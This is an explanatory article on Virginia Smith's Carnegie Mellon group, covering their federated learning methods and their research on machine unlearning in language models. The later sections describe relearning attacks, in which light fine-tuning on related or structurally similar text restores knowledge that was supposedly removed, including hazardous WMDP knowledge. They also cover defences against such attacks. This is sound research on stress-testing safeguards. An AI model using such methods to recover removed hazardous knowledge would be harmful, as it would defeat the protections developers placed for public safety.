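# Virginia Smith's students and collaborators, and their influence on federated learning and machine unlearning

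## The people and the two problems they work on

Virginia Smith is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). Her group works on two problems. One is federated learning, training a shared model on data that stays on many separate devices or at many institutions. The other is machine unlearning, changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Smith was publishing on federated learning by 2017. The group's papers on unlearning date from 2024 onwards and mostly concern large language models.

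Smith studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Virginia, according to *Virginia Smith*, a profile on the site of the machine learning podcast TWIML. She then earned a doctorate at UC Berkeley and did a postdoc at Stanford before joining Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). The biography for her April 2025 talk at the University of Pennsylvania, *Getting Lost in ML Safety Vibes*, gives her title as Leonardo Associate Professor of Machine Learning. Her awards include a Sloan fellowship and a place on MIT's 2021 list of innovators under 35. She still works on federated learning as well as unlearning. CMU lists federated learning among her interests, along with privacy, robustness, fine-tuning and the validation of language models, and the bibliography *Virginia Smith* on csauthors.net includes an unlearning benchmark from June 2025 and a federated learning paper from October.

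### Students, collaborators and peers

Tian Li worked with Smith as a doctoral student, according to UT Austin's *Tian Li*, and finished a thesis on learning in heterogeneous networks in 2023. Li's publication list includes at least seventeen papers with Smith. Among them are FedProx, a training method for unequal devices, and LEAF, a collection of data for testing federated learning.

Shengyuan Hu, whose doctorate Smith advised, worked on both federated learning and machine unlearning. The earliest federated learning papers Hu lists are about fairness and privacy. One of them, Ditto (2021), written with Li, gives each participant its own model alongside the shared one. The later relearning study examines whether supposedly unlearned knowledge returns when someone fine-tunes the model further on data that does not contain it.

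Two master's students joined for the unlearning work. Kale lists Smith and Aditi Raghunathan as advisers for a degree in machine learning. Yash Maurya was studying privacy engineering and was working with Smith on unlearning in language models in 2024, according to USENIX's *Yash Maurya*.

Pratiksha Thaker is an important contributor whose formal role is harder to determine. Thaker is first author of both the guardrail paper (a guardrail is a prompt or filter placed around a model that leaves its weights unchanged) and the critique of unlearning benchmarks, and a co-author of the relearning study. ML Anthology's *Thaker, Pratiksha* also lists a 2025 paper with Smith that names Thaker last, a position machine learning papers usually reserve for a senior author. This suggests Thaker is a colleague rather than a student, though author order is weak evidence of anyone's job.

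| Person | Relation to Smith | Main joint work | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian Li | Doctoral advisee | FedProx, LEAF, Ditto | Assistant professor, University of Chicago |
| Shengyuan Hu | Doctoral advisee | Ditto, relearning study | Research scientist, Meta |
| Neil Kale | Master's advisee, shared with Raghunathan | Benchmark critique; BLUR, a later unlearning benchmark | Fellow at Scale AI until January 2026 |
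| Yash Maurya | Master's student on the unlearning work | Guardrail paper, benchmark critique | Privacy engineer (2025) |
| Pratiksha Thaker | Co-author, role unconfirmed | Guardrail paper, benchmark critique | Unconfirmed |
| Kevin Kuo | Co-author, role unconfirmed | Tuning of federated training under noisy evaluation | Unconfirmed |
| Yiwei Fu | Co-author, role unconfirmed | Relearning study, BLUR | Unconfirmed |
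| Ken Liu | Co-author, role unconfirmed | Privacy and personalization in federated learning | Stanford University (2025) |

The University of Chicago confirms Li's post. Marlene Smith and Stacey Gray's *Event Report FPF July 2025 Roundtable*, on a meeting about unlearning at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, is the source for Liu's Stanford affiliation. So Liu, too, went from federated learning to unlearning, but some of Liu's interest in unlearning developed at another university, and crediting Virginia Smith's group with it would be an overstatement.

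Ameet Talwalkar and Zhiwei Steven Wu are CMU faculty, and neither was Smith's student. Talwalkar's background is in engineering large distributed systems. According to ExpertFile's *Ameet Talwalkar*, he led the first version of MLlib, the machine learning library of the data-processing system Apache Spark, and co-founded the company Determined AI. That background suits work on training across many machines, and he co-authored FedProx, LEAF and the group's survey of federated learning. He is not a co-author of the guardrail, relearning or benchmark papers.

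Wu co-wrote all three papers. CMU lists his interests as responsible AI, interactive learning and the economics of machine learning. His earlier papers with Hu and Smith fit those interests, covering private training for related tasks, fairness between groups, and joining a federated network, which one paper treats as a game. Wu seems to have brought the theory of privacy and fairness first to the federated work and then to unlearning. He joined the unlearning work after it had begun. Thaker, Maurya and Smith wrote the first version of the guardrail paper for a 2024 workshop, and Hu and Wu joined them for the longer preprint.

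### Federated learning

Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2017 for the company's mobile devices, as Innovators Under 35's *Virginia Smith* recounts. A keyboard app, say, improves if it can learn from what millions of people type, but few of them would want to upload all of it. The usual statement of the goal appears in *Federated Learning: Challenges, Methods, and Future Directions* (2019), a CMU blog post that goes with the survey by Li, Anit Kumar Sahu, Talwalkar and Smith:

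$$\min_w F(w), \qquad F(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k F_k(w)$$

Here $w$ is the list of the model's weights and $m$ is the number of clients, where a client is one participating device or institution. $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error on the data of client $k$, and $p_k$ is how much that client counts. The $p_k$ add up to one, and whoever runs the system chooses them. Setting $p_k = 1/m$ counts every client equally, while setting $p_k = n_k/n$, where $n_k$ is the client's number of examples and $n$ is the total, counts every example equally and so gives clients with more data more influence on the model.

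No single machine holds the data needed to minimize $F$ in the ordinary way. The standard method, FedAvg (short for federated averaging), works in rounds:

1. The server picks a sample of the clients that are available and sends them the current weights.
2. Each of these clients trains the model for a while on its own data, by ordinary gradient descent.
3. Each client sends back its new weights. The data stay where they were.
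4. The server averages the weights, counting clients with more examples for more, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

Step 2 reduces communication, because the more work a client does between messages, the fewer messages the system needs. Li (2023), in *Scalable and Trustworthy Learning in Heterogeneous Networks*, lists "extreme communication costs" first among the difficulties of federated networks.

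Training for many steps on each client can also make FedAvg settle on the wrong model. Suppose the model has a single weight and there are two clients that count equally. Client A's error is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$. Client B's error is $\tfrac{9}{2}(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 10$ and rises much more steeply. Their average error $F$ is lowest at $w = 9$. If each client trains until it can improve no further, A sends back 0, B sends back 10, and the server averages them to 5. Every later round also ends at 5, where $F$ is 62.5, compared with 22.5 at the true minimum. If each client had taken only one small step per round, FedAvg would have been equivalent to gradient descent on $F$ and would have approached 9, but with many more messages.

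Researchers call such differences between clients heterogeneity. The example shows only statistical heterogeneity, meaning differences in data, but even this causes two separate problems. The first is that averaging gives the wrong value of $w$. The second is that even at the right value, $w = 9$, client A has a model far from the one that suits it. The Innovators Under 35 profile gives an everyday example of the second problem, in which speech recognition works well on average but fails for a speaker with an unfamiliar accent. Helping that speaker requires a different objective or more than one model, not a better way of minimizing $F$.

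The other kind is systems heterogeneity, which means that phones differ in memory, battery and connection. Waiting for the slowest phone delays all the others, but a server that drops slow phones trains mostly on data from people with fast ones. If those people speak or type differently from other users, the hardware differences also cause a statistical problem, because the training data no longer represents everyone.

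### Machine unlearning

Unlearning starts after a model has been trained, when someone asks a company to delete their data or a developer finds that the model can recite a copyrighted book. By then the model has already learned from the material, and a neural network doesn't store it in a row that can easily be deleted, as a database does. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad connect unlearning to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which give people rights over data about them.

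Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, judges unlearning against a model retrained on the same data minus the information to be unlearned. If $D$ is the training data, $S$ the part to remove and $A$ the training procedure, the target is $A(D \setminus S)$. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two retrainings would not give identical weights. The formal definitions therefore compare the range of models that unlearning and retraining can each produce.

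Exact unlearning meets this target by construction. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch without $S$. Another method takes less compute: separate parts of the system are trained on separate portions of the data, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one part. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model and tries to imitate the retrained one with far less compute. Some approximate methods come with a proof that their result is statistically close to a retrained model, but mainly for simple models, and the methods commonly used on large language models generally have no such proof. Even exact unlearning only guarantees that the deleted data was not used to train the new model, which may still be able to infer a deleted fact from the remaining data.

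The material to remove is called the forget set, and what the model should keep is the retain set. Georgiev, Park and colleagues use the Harry Potter books to explain why both are needed. Much of the books' text is ordinary English, so simply spoiling the model's performance on them would probably make it lose a good deal of English too. Researchers therefore test a model with questions about the forget set, which it should fail, and questions about the retain set, which it should still get right. For language models, "forget set" is often used more loosely to mean a sample of text that represents a topic, since nobody can list every web page that mentions Harry Potter.

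Three approximate methods recur in the group's papers and in related work. One, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the text to be forgotten less probable instead of more probable. It has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always shrink further, and the changes can severely damage the rest of the model.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adds a brake. Its loss on a forget-set answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

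$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ a setting that controls how sharply the brake works. At the start the two probabilities are equal and NPO pushes exactly as gradient ascent does. As the answer becomes less probable than it was originally, the push fades towards zero.

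RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, targets a model's internal activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, rather than its output probabilities. On text the model should forget, RMU pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction, which scrambles them for later layers. On text the model should retain, it penalizes differences from the original model's activations.

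The three common benchmarks differ in what they ask a model to forget:

- TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove some. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot know about them from anywhere else, and a comparison model that never saw the removed ones costs little to make.
- WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model should drop to the level of guessing on these and keep its scores on general knowledge.
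- Who's Harry Potter began as a Microsoft experiment in making a language model forget the Harry Potter books. Other researchers have since used the model and the topic as a test, with prompts that a reader of the books could complete.

### What the two problems have in common

Both problems concern the control that people have over their data. Federated learning lets a hospital contribute to a model without handing over its records, and unlearning is meant to let a patient take a contribution back. The weights that a client sends to the server can still reveal something about its data, so Liu and Smith (2023), in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning*, combine federated training with differential privacy. This technique adds random noise so that the result depends only slightly on any one contribution. What counts as one contribution depends on the client. On a phone network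 each client is one person, so protecting the client protects the person. But a hospital is one client with thousands of people's records, so the noise has to protect each record. Smith discussed this difference in her talk *On Privacy and Personalization in Federated Learning*.

The link is weaker for WMDP, because questions about dangerous pathogens don't involve anyone's personal data, and the developer or the public is the one who wants control.

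Success is also hard to check in both problems. A federated server cannot see the data, so it has to ask clients how well the model does on theirs. Only a sample of clients respond, the sample may be unrepresentative, and any noise added for privacy makes their reports less accurate. A 2023 paper by Kuo, Thaker, Talwalkar, Smith and others examines how these limits affect the choice of training settings. In unlearning, the model should be compared with a retrained one, but approximate methods are meant to avoid retraining. TOFU is small enough to make retraining practical. Elsewhere, researchers test the model with questions, but a wrong answer may mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model has merely stopped producing it. Evaluating unlearning "remains technically challenging", according to *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, a software suite for the purpose. Part of *OpenUnlearning*, a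 project for testing unlearning by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, tests the evaluation methods themselves.

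## Training one model across unequal devices

Smith's federated learning research grew out of CoCoA, a method for data centers that she developed with Martin Jaggi, Michael Jordan and others. CoCoA trains a model on data spread over several machines. Each machine works on a smaller problem made from its own share of the data, then sends out a single update. It doesn't have to solve that problem exactly, so the operator can choose how much computing to do between messages. CoCoA splits up the training by using the dual problem, a reformulation with one variable per example, which is easy to divide between machines. Solving the dual also solves the original problem if the loss is convex, meaning that any local minimum is a global one, but this generally isn't true for neural networks.

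In *Federated Multi-Task Learning* (2017), Smith, Chao-Kai Chiang, Maziar Sanjabi and Talwalkar extended CoCoA to phones and other small devices. Their method, MOCHA, trains a separate model for each client while learning which clients are similar, so that a client with little data can benefit from the data of similar clients. It also lets a slow client do less work in a round, or none. But MOCHA also depends on the dual problem, so it doesn't carry over to deep learning, as Li, Sahu and colleagues pointed out in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018). Their own method, FedProx, works for deep learning and, like MOCHA, lets clients do unequal amounts of work, but it trains a single shared model.

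### FedProx

FedProx makes two changes to FedAvg, the standard method in which clients train locally and a server averages their models. One is a penalty. Instead of minimizing only its own loss $F_k(w)$, each client approximately minimizes

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

where $w_t$ is the shared model that the server sent out at the start of the round. The added part, the proximal term, makes it costly for a client to move far from the shared model, and $\mu$ sets how costly.

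The other change is that a FedProx server averages in whatever work slow clients have done by the deadline, whereas operators of FedAvg commonly drop those clients. With $\mu = 0$ and the same amount of work from every client, FedProx is identical to FedAvg.

A small example shows what the penalty does. Client A's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, client B's is $2(w-1)^2$, and the two count equally. A's gradient is $w$ and B's is $4(w-1)$. These cancel at $w = 0.8$, which is therefore the best shared value. If both clients train to the end under FedAvg, A returns 0, B returns 1, and the server averages them to 0.5. Under FedProx, A returns $\mu w_t/(1+\mu)$ and B returns $(4+\mu w_t)/(4+\mu)$. The average stops changing when

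$$w = \frac{4(1+\mu)}{8+5\mu}$$

| $\mu$ | Value at which training settles | Average loss there | Share of the remaining distance covered per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FedAvg) | 0.50 | 0.313 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.243 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.202 | 19% |

The lowest possible average loss is 0.200, at 0.8. The penalty reduces the error, but no finite $\mu$ eliminates it, and a stronger penalty requires more rounds. To cover 99% of the distance to the point where it settles, FedProx needs five rounds with $\mu = 1$ and 23 with $\mu = 10$.

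Li and colleagues proved that FedProx converges if the clients are not too different. Their measure of difference is

$$B(w) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_k\left[\lVert \nabla F_k(w)\rVert^2\right]}{\lVert \nabla f(w)\rVert^2}}$$

where $f$ is the overall loss and $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the weighted average over clients. This compares the size of the clients' individual gradients with the size of the overall gradient. If all clients have the same loss, $B$ is 1. If they pull in opposite directions, their gradients largely cancel and $B$ is large. The bounded-dissimilarity assumption is that, for some $\epsilon > 0$, $B$ stays below a fixed limit wherever $\lVert \nabla f(w)\rVert^2 > \epsilon$.

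The proof therefore leaves out the region close to the optimum, where the overall gradient nearly vanishes. In the example, $B$ is about 2.5 at $w = 0.62$ and 8.4 at $w = 0.76$. It grows without limit as $w$ approaches 0.8, because the clients' gradients there are 0.8 and −0.8, which average to zero. In the convex case, Li and colleagues choose a $\mu$ proportional to $B^2$, so a more accurate answer requires a larger $\mu$, as in the table. They also say that their analysis doesn't show that FedProx is faster than ordinary distributed gradient descent, which communicates after every step.

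The main comparison of FedProx with FedAvg used one synthetic dataset and four real ones: handwritten digits, handwritten letters, Shakespeare's plays and tweets. In the hardest setting, 90% of the clients chosen in each round were slow and might not complete 20 passes over their data. FedAvg dropped these clients, while FedProx kept their work, which was a random number of passes between one and 20. With the best $\mu$ for each dataset, FedProx's test accuracy was on average 22 percentage points higher than FedAvg's.

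Some of that gain came from the partial work alone. Li and colleagues also ran FedProx with $\mu = 0$, which keeps the slow clients' work but has no penalty, and training was faster and steadier than under FedAvg. A positive $\mu$ improved it further. They show these results in graphs but don't report how much each part contributed to the 22 points. The server chose only ten clients per round, so FedAvg had just one client's model left after dropping nine. On two of the five datasets, the best $\mu$ was 0.01 or less, a very weak penalty. Partial work probably accounts for much of the gain, at least on those two.

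Li and colleagues may also have put FedAvg at a disadvantage by choosing the learning rate, the size of each training step, using one local pass per round and then keeping it for 20 passes. A rate that suits one pass can push clients' models too far apart over 20, which is the problem the penalty is meant to solve.

### Criticism and later comparisons

In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) disputed the value of the penalty. They derived a better bound for FedAvg and found that, under the assumptions of the FedProx proof, it needs the same order of rounds as FedProx. They concluded that FedProx "does not have any theoretical advantage". They also considered it a strong assumption that clients hardly disagree at the optimum. The clients in the example above do disagree there, with gradients of 0.8 and −0.8.

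SCAFFOLD removes the disagreement by correcting each local step. Client $i$ keeps an estimate $c_i$ of its own gradient, the server keeps the average $c$ of these estimates, and the client trains with its gradient plus $c - c_i$. At $w = 0.8$, with accurate estimates, the correction exactly cancels each client's gradient, so neither client changes the model and training can settle at the right answer. However, clients must store their estimates between rounds and exchange them along with the model.

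Li and colleagues had tried a related correction, adapted from a data-center method called DANE, and found that it did worse than FedProx on heterogeneous data. Their version had to make a new estimate of the overall gradient in each round from the few clients taking part, whereas SCAFFOLD's clients keep their estimates between rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues also relate their correction to the one in CoCoA and thank Smith for suggestions on the paper.

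In their main experiment, Karimireddy and colleagues divided images of handwritten characters among 100 clients and counted the rounds needed to reach 50% accuracy. With the images sorted by label and one local pass per round, SCAFFOLD took 77 rounds, FedAvg took 258, and FedProx had not reached 50% after 1,000. When 10% of each client's data came from the same mix, SCAFFOLD took 62 rounds, FedAvg 74 and FedProx 979. FedProx did poorly, but the experiment fixed $\mu$ at 1, and Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that tuning it could help. Every sampled client also did the same amount of work, so there was no partial work for FedProx to use.

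Later comparisons often also leave out partial work, in effect testing only FedProx's penalty. In *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave all 30 clients ten local passes per round and tuned $\mu$ over seven values from 0 to 100. Across the five methods they tested, performance suffered mainly when the clients' data differed extremely, so a penalty may help little in milder cases.

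The penalty can matter far more when FedAvg fails. *A Robust Federated Learning Approach for Combating Attacks Against IoT Systems* (2025) reports 28.88% accuracy for FedAvg on unevenly distributed data. FedProx reached 58.46% with $\mu = 0.01$ and 71.88% with $\mu = 0.04$. SCAFFOLD reached only 18.78%, far enough below FedAvg that its settings may have been unsuitable. The 13-point gap between the two FedProx results shows that such comparisons can depend heavily on tuning.

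*Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) also favors FedProx, though by much less. In its simulated heart disease task, FedProx reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for SCAFFOLD and 84.5% for FedNova, which adjusts for clients taking different numbers of local steps. The paper calls FedProx the state of the art for clinical data, but a half-point lead on one simulated task is far too little to support that.

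### Fairness and personal models

FedProx is still a method for finding one model with a low average loss, and a low average can hide clients for whom the model works badly. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019), Li, Sanjabi, Ahmad Beirami and Smith changed the objective itself. Their q-FFL minimizes

$$\sum_{k} \frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

where $p_k$ is how much client $k$ counts. With $q = 0$ this is the usual average. A larger $q$ gives more influence to clients whose loss is high. In the two-client example, the usual optimum of 0.8 leaves A with a loss of 0.32 and B with 0.08. With $q = 1$ the best value moves to about 0.72, and the losses become 0.26 and 0.16. As $q$ grows, $w$ approaches two thirds, where both clients have a loss of 0.22. The average loss rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22, in exchange for equality. On real data the exchange was cheaper: Li and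 colleagues reported that q-FFL cut the variance of accuracy across clients by 45% on average, with about the same mean accuracy.

Favoring clients with high losses has a drawback. A client may have a high loss because its data is corrupt, or because someone is trying to sabotage the model, and q-FFL then gives that client more influence. Li, Hu, Beirami and Smith addressed this conflict in Ditto (2021) by giving every client a personal model $v_k$, which minimizes

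$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2$$

where $w^*$ is the shared model. The penalty has the same form as in FedProx but a different purpose. In FedProx the client's model is a step on the way to the shared one, while in Ditto it is the model that the client will actually use. With $\lambda = 0$ clients learn alone, and with a very large $\lambda$ they all use the shared model.

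In the example, with $w^* = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 1$, A gets a personal model of 0.4 and B gets 0.96, and both have much lower losses than at 0.8. A and B could reduce their training losses to zero by ignoring the shared model, but a real client with little data would then risk fitting noise in its own sample. The link to $w^*$ lets the client benefit from other clients' data. In experiments with malicious clients, Li, Hu and their co-authors found that Ditto gave honest clients more accurate models than existing methods for resisting attacks, and that accuracy varied less among those clients.

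### Testing federated methods

Results like these depend on how researchers divide the data. They can conveniently split an ordinary dataset unevenly, for example by giving each client only two of the ten digits. LEAF, which Sebastian Caldas, Li, Smith, Talwalkar and others released in 2018, divides data by the people who produced it. Each client is one writer's handwriting, one Twitter account or one speaking role in Shakespeare. These clients have very different amounts of data. In the Shakespeare data that Li and colleagues used for FedProx, the 143 roles average 3,616 examples, with a standard deviation of 6,808.

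Studies that use LEAF data don't always split it naturally. For the FedProx experiments, Li and colleagues took ten letters from the handwriting data and assigned five to each client. In *Med-MMFL*, Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues (2026) count LEAF among the early benchmarks with realistic splits, but they built their own because LEAF has no medical data and no tasks that combine several kinds of input.

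Even with a realistic benchmark, tuning a model is easier than it would be in practice, because the researcher can test every candidate setting on all the data. In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (2023), Kuo, Thaker, Talwalkar, Smith and others studied what happens when the server has to choose settings such as the learning rate from imperfect reports. One source of error is that only some clients are sampled. If a model's accuracy varies between clients with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over ten random clients has a standard error of about six points, which is easily enough to make the worse of two settings look better.

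Privacy adds more error. If one client's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1, that client can change an average over $S$ clients by at most $1/S$. A standard way to protect $M$ such averages with a total privacy budget of $\varepsilon$ is to add random noise of average size

$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon S}$$

to each. With 16 settings to compare, 100 clients and $\varepsilon = 1$, this comes to 16 percentage points. Testing more settings makes every test less reliable.

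Kuo and colleagues found that even small amounts of noise could make sophisticated tuning methods perform no better than simple ones. They proposed choosing settings on public data that resembles the clients' data, which works only if such data exists. Their finding also matters for FedProx, because the gains from its penalty depend on a well-chosen $\mu$, and a server that receives results from few clients may not be able to choose it reliably. Li and colleagues had suggested raising $\mu$ by 0.1 whenever the loss rises and lowering it by 0.1 after five consecutive falls. This worked in their simulations, but it still requires a reliable measurement of the loss.

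### How far the methods spread

Software gives the clearest evidence that people outside the group took up FedProx. Flower (2023), an open-source framework for federated learning, announced an implementation of the FedProx experiments that February. Flower's *FedProx* documentation describes how Charles Beauville and Javier Fernandez-Marques rebuilt the test on handwritten digits, with 1,000 clients and up to 90% of those chosen in a round running slow. They ran each configuration five times and, to match the original, had FedAvg drop slow clients. Others can use the project to check that the experiment can be repeated, but it doesn't settle whether FedProx should have been compared with a stronger version of FedAvg.

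Flower also includes FedProx as a built-in strategy. According to Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedprox*, it behaves identically to FedAvg on the server but differs in what the clients minimize. Its inclusion makes FedProx easy to try but doesn't show that anyone runs it in a product.

Researchers also use FedProx as a baseline, a standard method against which new ones are compared. *ProFed* (2025), a benchmark for clients whose data depends on their location, tests FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD. Chhetri and colleagues test these three methods and three others on five medical datasets. *Federated Learning for Diffusion Models* (2025), which is about training image generators, includes FedProx among its comparisons. In one of the paper's hardest settings, its own method beat SCAFFOLD, the strongest of the older methods, by a wide margin. Researchers who use FedProx as a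 baseline expect their readers to know it, but would not necessarily choose it themselves.

Not every study uses FedProx as a baseline. In *FedCoT-VQA*, Lu, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained part of a system that answers questions about videos. They compared their method with FedAvg and four newer methods, but not with FedProx. The newer methods are designed for fine-tuning large models by training a small set of added weights, an approach that became common after FedProx appeared. Lu and colleagues ran their experiments on Flower, a framework that includes FedProx, so a paper's use of a framework is not evidence that it used every method in it.

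Citations are even weaker evidence, because a count gives the same weight to very different uses. Karimireddy and colleagues cite FedProx to dispute its advantage, while the heart disease paper recommends it and the diffusion paper reports outperforming it.

Outside judges tested the group's work on personal models in the US and UK governments' privacy-enhancing technologies prize challenges of 2022–23. Liu, Hu, Wu and Smith won first place on the US side in pandemic forecasting, where several institutions had to predict infections without pooling their records. As in Ditto, a penalty tied each institution's model to a common one, here the average of all the models. The team also added noise to protect individual records. A stronger tie helps cancel that noise, because averaging evens it out, but makes each model fit its institution's own population less well. Liu and Smith describe this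 balance as central to their design. The judges preferred the approach to its competitors on synthetic data, which is a harder test than a citation but still well short of use by a health agency.

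## How unlearned models recover knowledge, and unlearning by retraining

An unlearned model that stops giving an answer may still contain the information needed to produce it. Hu, Fu, Wu and Smith (2024) tested for this in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, which appeared at ICLR in 2025. They fine-tuned unlearned models on small amounts of harmless text and found that the forgotten answers often came back.

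### What the tester may use

The tester can fine-tune the unlearned model, either because its weights are public or because a company sells fine-tuning as an online service. The tester doesn't have the original model or the complete forget set.

The fine-tuning text may be related to the test questions but must not contain the answers. Otherwise, the model might answer correctly only because it learned the fact again. Hu and colleagues point to earlier work by Lynch and others, who fine-tuned on the first three Harry Potter books. Those books contain the answers to some of their test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

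Hu and colleagues credit earlier relearning tests to Lynch and others and to Tamirisa and others. Their own tests added control over the overlap between the fine-tuning text and the questions. They also acknowledge similar findings in two later papers, by Łucki and others and by Deeb and Roger. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that, in one of Deeb and Roger's experiments, fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry brought back unlearned knowledge of business.

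### A worked example

Hu and colleagues built a toy experiment to show how an answer can return without appearing in the text:

1. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on lists of common first names until it could recite them exactly. Some lists repeated the pair "Anthony Mark".
2. They made the model unlearn the lists with that pair, until it never produced the pair in tests.
3. They cut those lists off right after "Anthony" and fine-tuned the model on what was left, so it never saw "Mark" in this step.
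4. They gave it 100 new lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often "Mark" came next.

| Steps of relearning | Pair repeated once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The first column of results is a rough control. If fine-tuning on names made every name more likely, "Mark" should sometimes have appeared there too.

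Hu and colleagues trace the effect to the way most unlearning methods treat text. For a text $x$ and model weights $w$, the methods minimize a loss of the form

$$L(x,w) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=2}^{|x|} \ell(x_i \mid x_{<i}, w)$$

where $x_i$ is one token (a word or part of a word) and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Each term makes one token less probable in its place. No term is there to break the association between one part of the text and another. When fine-tuning made "Anthony" probable again, "Mark" after "Anthony" became more probable as well.

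*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Training on one text also changes the probabilities of other texts, and the change is larger when the texts are strongly coupled inside the model. That would explain why more repetitions made "Mark" easier to recover. The theory covers gradient ascent and NPO, which change token probabilities, but not RMU, which scrambles internal activations.

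### Recovery on the benchmarks

On TOFU, Hu and colleagues chose one book by each of ten invented authors, fine-tuned the unlearned model on questions that didn't mention the book, and tested whether the model could name it. For Harry Potter, they left every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" out of the fine-tuning text and tested whether the model could produce her name. In both cases, they recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time after light unlearning. The TOFU result is more convincing because the book titles are invented.

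Recovery became harder after deeper unlearning, and more relearning didn't always help. On TOFU, success fell once relearning went past 40 steps.

For the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, another language model graded answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning, close to the score before unlearning. These grades are less clear evidence than a recovered book title, because gradient ascent can leave a model writing near-nonsense and part of the rise may come from recovered fluency. In a separate run, Hu and colleagues unlearned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. For NPO, relearning then raised the score from 1 to 5.08, compared with 5.92 for the original model.

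RMU resisted relearning better. Relearning easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not effectively get it to complete sentences again. A developer who tested only one of these tasks could reach the wrong conclusion about RMU. Hu and colleagues had much more success when they knew which layer RMU had altered.

The models all date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most eight billion parameters, so the study doesn't establish how easily much larger models relearn.

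### Topic or syntax

Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the text is related to the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence structure matters more than topic. They also dispute the evidence from BLUR, the group's later benchmark, which compares relearning texts of high, medium and low relevance. The texts differed in length, so one pass over each gave the model different amounts of training. When Yoon and colleagues gave each text the same number of training steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well.

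Their main experiment separates topic from structure. A Llama-2 model first unlearned ten TOFU authors, and the test was whether it could give an author's full name. One relearning set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, but of different authors. To measure structural similarity, Yoon and colleagues used

$$1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

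where $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other. The same-topic set scored 0.23 against the test questions and the same-structure set 0.45. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-topic questions recovered nothing, while the same-structure questions brought names back within a few updates. This is all the more striking because the same-topic set includes the authors' names.

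Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is ...") and a keyword, the name. Unlearning suppressed the template more than the name. Fine-tuning on other authors' names then restored the template, which also led the model to produce the unlearned name again.

Some of Hu and colleagues' own results fit this account. In the toy experiment, the name "Anthony" alone helped very little when the text around it changed. English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair in every test, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" recovered it in only 9%, no better than gibberish, and lists of women's names recovered it in 20%.

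But TOFU's questions follow rigid patterns, so it suits the syntax explanation unusually well. On WMDP and Harry Potter, the similarity scores of the three BLUR texts differ by less than 0.05, which is too little to show that structure explains recovery in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues' central finding holds under either explanation, because the model still contains the answer in both cases.

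The syntax account suggests paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning as a remedy, so that no single template dominates. When Yoon and colleagues did this, no names returned after 50 unlearning steps. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, and its average score on the retained authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

### Defences against relearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a small, hostile change to the weights. Their defence, sharpness-aware minimization, looks for weights at which the forget loss $\ell_f$ stays low even after the worst change of size $\rho$. To a first approximation it minimizes

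$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert$$

Suppose two models both have a forget loss of 1, but their gradients have lengths 0.5 and 5. With $\rho = 0.1$, the method scores them 1.05 and 1.5. The first model's lower score is better, because a small change to its weights undoes less of the unlearning. Fan and colleagues report consistent improvements on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for copyrighted text. But the guarantee only covers weight changes up to size $\rho$, and someone who fine-tunes for longer can exceed that.

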